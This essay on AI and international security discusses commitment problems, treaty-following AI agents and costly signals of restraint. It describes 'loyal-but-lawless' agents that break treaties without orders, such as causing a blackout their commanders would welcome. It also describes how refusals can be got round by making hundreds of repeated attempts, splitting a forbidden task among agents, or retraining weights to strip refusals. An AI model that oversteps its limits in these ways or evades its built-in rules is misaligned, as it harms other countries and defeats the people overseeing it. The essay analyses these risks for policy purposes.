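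B knows exactly what A wants in this example, so learning more about A's intentions would not help. Proof that A's AI obeys A could make matters worse by convincing B that the shift in power is real. Powell gives a historical case in which clearer information made war more likely. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

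The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem adds more to the risk of a pre-emptive war than hidden information does. Other researchers think a preventive war over AI is unlikely, and there has never been one to study.

### How loyal agents weaken treaties

O'Keefe saw early on that AI agents could make agreements harder to reach. He imagined two AI companies that agree to take the same safety precautions and share the profits. One then builds an agent whose goal is to enrich that company's shareholders. The agent could earn money in secret and send it straight to them, so the other company would never find anything to claim. If each company expects this, neither will sign. O'Keefe thought countries that gave up military AI in return for security guarantees would face the same difficulty.

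In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) develop this point for states. They worry about "loyal-but-lawless" agents, which serve their government faithfully but break its treaties whenever that seems to help. Such an agent might act without an order. If the cyber command's agent worked out that its commanders would welcome a blackout in B's capital, it could cause one and leave them able to deny responsibility. B could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack and would probably assume someone had. A government that meant to keep its treaties would therefore have trouble proving it.

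Human officials are a better safeguard because they may refuse or leak, and they have to worry about foreign sanctions and their careers. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, people who delegated tasks to AI agents often found ways to get them to cheat without saying exactly what to do. The AI agents also complied with such requests much more often than human agents did. The experiments studied individuals, but officials who wanted to evade a treaty could use AI agents in the same way.

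### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that obey their principals unless an instruction would breach a named treaty. The idea adapts law-following AI, but the foreign state helps write the rules. That state could insist on protection from blackouts and blockades, which domestic law rarely gives it.

Suppose A and B sign a treaty that forbids their agents to damage each other's public electricity supply. A's cyber command then orders its agent to halt production at a missile factory in B. One way to build the agent would have it reason as follows:

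1. Before accepting the order, it checks whether the goal or any step of its plan might breach the treaty. It notices that the quickest way to stop the factory is to disable a substation.
2. It finds the relevant article and considers what the words could plausibly mean. The substation mainly serves the factory, but also supplies a few hundred homes.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it consults other sources, such as the rulings of an arbitration panel, and ranks the possible interpretations.
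4. It estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty and compares the result with the legal risk that the two states agreed to accept.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to stop the factory. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The agent checks whether an act is lawful and does not consider how breaking the treaty would hurt A. If it worked as designed, it would therefore keep A's promise even after A had become too powerful for others to punish. In the earlier example, agents that managed A's payments could pay B its 30 next year even though A would by then prefer to keep the money.

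AI agents can search very long documents quickly, so states could write much more detailed treaties. These treaties might list particular military bases and undersea cables, give each side different duties, or include rules that apply only if a certain technology appears. But negotiators would still have to agree on every clause, and a longer text may contain more contradictions.

Legal skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle. AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest in arguing international law, received average to superior marks and occasionally near-perfect ones, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents of 2025 were still too brittle for this use, but models have improved a lot since.

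Partiality is harder to fix, and greater skill could make it worse. Governments' lawyers look for the most favourable interpretation they can defend, and A would probably want its agents to do the same. A very capable agent might justify the attack on the substation so well that nobody could find the flaw. It might also argue that treaties bind states and that it is not a state. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest naming the agents in the treaty to close that loophole, and having a panel of human arbitrators settle disputed meanings.

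Treaty partners could also tamper with the evidence. Under international law, anyone interpreting a treaty must consider how its parties have applied it, so a state could flood the internet with false accounts of past practice. A network of pro-Russian propaganda websites called Pravda published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently in a similar attempt to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. Letting agents consult only an authenticated archive would make such tampering much harder.

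### Four ways to make a promise expensive

To make an American promise of restraint believable, Patell and Guest begin with costly signals, which they divide into four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would disgrace leaders who broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
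| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of the money back if it acts as promised | A deposit that it forfeits if it attacks |

Scholars developed most of these ideas to explain how a state shows it is willing to fight, but showing that it will hold back is harder. Suppose A and B would each lose 20 in a war now. If B lets A finish its AI, A gains a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government in A would then gain 100 by conquering B, while a peaceful one would gain nothing. B would lose 100 if conquered.

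If A's government burns money to show good faith, B learns nothing. A peaceful government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 from conquest, so it can match any sum a peaceful government would pay. Instalments also fail, because A pays them whether or not it attacks.

Peaceful behaviour in the meantime is also weak evidence. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models of Fearon and Powell predict a rising state will want peace so that its power can keep growing. They mention Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that did not wait. But an aggressive government expecting a superintelligence would have an excellent reason to wait.

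A tied-hands promise protects B only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what A's government would gain from conquest. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by conquering B, a penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 ahead, so it would conquer. A penalty of 110 would leave it 10 worse off, so it would keep its promise.

Even then, B does not learn which kind of government it faces, because both kinds would make the vow in order to avoid a war. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused while B catches up. In the example, that government would reveal itself by refusing the vow if the penalty were at least 120 and it expected to lose at least 20 by holding back.

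No one seems likely to impose a penalty that large. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments would have little leverage over a country that could defeat them all. A government may still prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, which would give it some reason to keep the promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough.

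The United States could also back its promise with a deposit, which would not depend on anyone's disapproval. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This avoids having to decide when to return the deposit. If the deposit were money, an aggressive government could wait to get it back and then attack. But the chips would have to be worth more than a conquest, and a country with powerful AI might easily replace them or take them back by force. The host's best protection would be to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, which would force the United States to strike two targets at once.

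Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack, and switches that would cut power to a country's military data centres if it struck first. Either side might try to trick such devices: A could fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and B could fake an American attack to shut down the data centres. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters B's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the missile only needs to detect its own location. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and are not sure that it should.

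### Respect for sovereignty as a design rule

A government could instead try to make an attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It could remove dangerous abilities from its AI, for example by training a model that cannot design new weapons. But these abilities tend to emerge as models improve in general, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Or the AI could keep the abilities but refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, whoever gave the order.

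To produce such refusals, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for national sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The specification for the cyber command's agent might forbid it to help overthrow another government or destroy a country's ability to defend itself. Engineers would then train the agent to comply, much as they train commercial models to refuse to help with bioweapons.

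In its modest form, this is only a signal. The government could still bypass the rule, but only by taking an awkward extra step. Patell and Guest would make that step more awkward by requiring a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removed the rule, and strict limits on who could use the altered model.

The rule would also be hard to word. Patell and Guest are concerned with threats to a country's survival, so a rule that matched their aim would forbid conquest but might allow a two-day blackout. A broader rule would raise disputes over what sovereignty covers. Beijing regards American arms sales to Taiwan as a violation of Chinese sovereignty, and no American government would accept an AI that treated them as one.

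### How a government could get round the rule

The more ambitious version of the promise would guarantee that every American AI system always respected other countries' sovereignty. Suppose the cyber command's agent has this rule built in, and a later government wants to use the agent to disable B's nuclear forces.

If the AI refused a forbidden request, the government could ask again. Patell and Guest note that nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, although the studies they cite date from 2023 and some newer models are much harder to trick. A government can also make more attempts than an ordinary user. If an agent refuses a forbidden request 99 per cent of the time, operators who try 500 independent versions of it have a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one will work. They could also divide the job among many agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might judge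 its own small task lawful even if the whole operation was plainly unlawful.

The operators probably wouldn't need tricks, because anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it. Researchers have removed refusals cheaply this way. B would therefore need proof that the finished agent had the rule and that nobody had changed the agent since. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest checking that the weights running in a data centre match an approved version. They point out that some companies already let foreign governments inspect their source code at secure sites. But a military would be much more reluctant to let a rival near the computers that run its cyber agents.

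Inspecting the declared agents would not rule out an undeclared one. Maas and Olasunkanmi, like Katzke and Futerman, think large data centres are hard to hide. This is more reassuring about new models than about altered copies of old ones, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A secret site with a retrained copy could therefore be much smaller than the data centre that produced the original.

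Even if every current agent kept the rule, the next generation might not. AI systems already help to build their successors, so the rule would have to forbid them to help build any model that lacked it. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing the rule on intact, the rule would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. Automated AI research might produce ten generations quickly. Patell and Guest also warn that a method for permanently fixing an AI's behaviour could preserve a bad rule as easily as a good one.

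Finally, a government could use an AI's inventions for purposes the AI would refuse to serve. An agent might design a better sensor for mapping the sea floor, and the navy might then use it to find B's submarines without the agent's help. To prevent this, the rule would have to keep AI out of any research with possible military uses, which includes much of physics, chemistry and biology. A country that accepted such a rule would give up many of the benefits it wanted AI for.

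These obstacles are serious for a promise that must hold forever against a determined government, but less so for a narrower one. A treaty that protected a list of power stations would not have to cover every invention, and B would quickly notice a power outage, although it might struggle to prove who caused it.

### What the government would have to give up

All of this requires progress on alignment, because engineers who cannot get an agent to reliably follow its commanders' instructions cannot get it to follow a treaty either. But the same progress would let a government build an agent that obeys every order, including orders to break the treaty, so showing that it can build a treaty-following agent does not show that it has built one.

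The government must also accept that if it wants to break the treaty, a treaty-following agent will defy it and uphold what an earlier government agreed to. To make the promise last, the government would have to give up the power to retrain the agent at will, and might then be unable to correct a dangerous fault. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents.

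The conflict is less severe if the government gives up only some of its control. B has no reason to object if A can switch its agent off, because an agent that is off cannot attack. B worries that A might change the agent's rules or replace the agent with one that has none. A could therefore keep the off switch and agree that both governments must approve any change to the treaty rules. This would go further than the coded locks on nuclear warheads, which do not restrain the government that owns them. It would also give B some power over A's defences, since B could block the repair of a real fault.

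A withdrawal clause might be easier to accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving. Under a similar clause, agents could keep following their treaty until the notice ran out. A would remain free to change its mind, but B would get a warning instead of a surprise attack. The warning would be of little use if A had already gained a decisive advantage and B could no longer respond.

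A government might accept some loss of control out of self-interest. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from reassuring its rivals because even a preventive war that it won would do it severe harm. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some of its capacity to win a nuclear war. But the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's much milder restrictions suggests that it would resist rules a foreign government had helped to write.

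### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that the measures available now would probably not fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. But they think rivals are unlikely to be so certain, so the United States may only have to lower the overall risk enough that a preventive war doesn't seem worthwhile.

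If B again stands to lose 20 from war and 100 from conquest, it attacks when the chance of conquest is above 20 per cent. Suppose B sees a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that A will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that A would then use it to conquer B. The overall risk is 28 per cent, so B attacks. If A's promises lower the last chance from 50 to 35 per cent, the overall risk falls to just under 20 per cent and B holds back. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, the promises would have to lower the chance of A using it for conquest to 20 per cent.

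Several weak measures might achieve this together. A sovereignty rule that A could remove, a treaty with a notice period, and more oversight by Congress would each make an attack slower or more embarrassing. Regular diplomacy could help B judge whether A's aims were changing. The promise might not have to last forever, because B may expect to catch up or find other protection within a few years.

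This is the best case for using AI to support a promise, and it depends heavily on what B believed beforehand. It also assumes that the measures change only B's view of A's intentions. Patell and Guest acknowledge that some measures could alarm B in other ways. For example, they suggest the Pentagon stop withholding details of its most secret programmes from most of Congress when they involve weapons developed with AI. Announcing that reform might lead B to expect such weapons.

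Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, since a change in procedure is weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Stronger evidence could reverse the result. If A's efforts to reassure B also made B 90 per cent sure, rather than 70, that a decisive advantage was possible, the overall risk would be about 25 per cent, and B would attack after all. A convincing demonstration that A's agents always follow their specification might have this effect, because it would also show B that A had AI it could rely on in a war.
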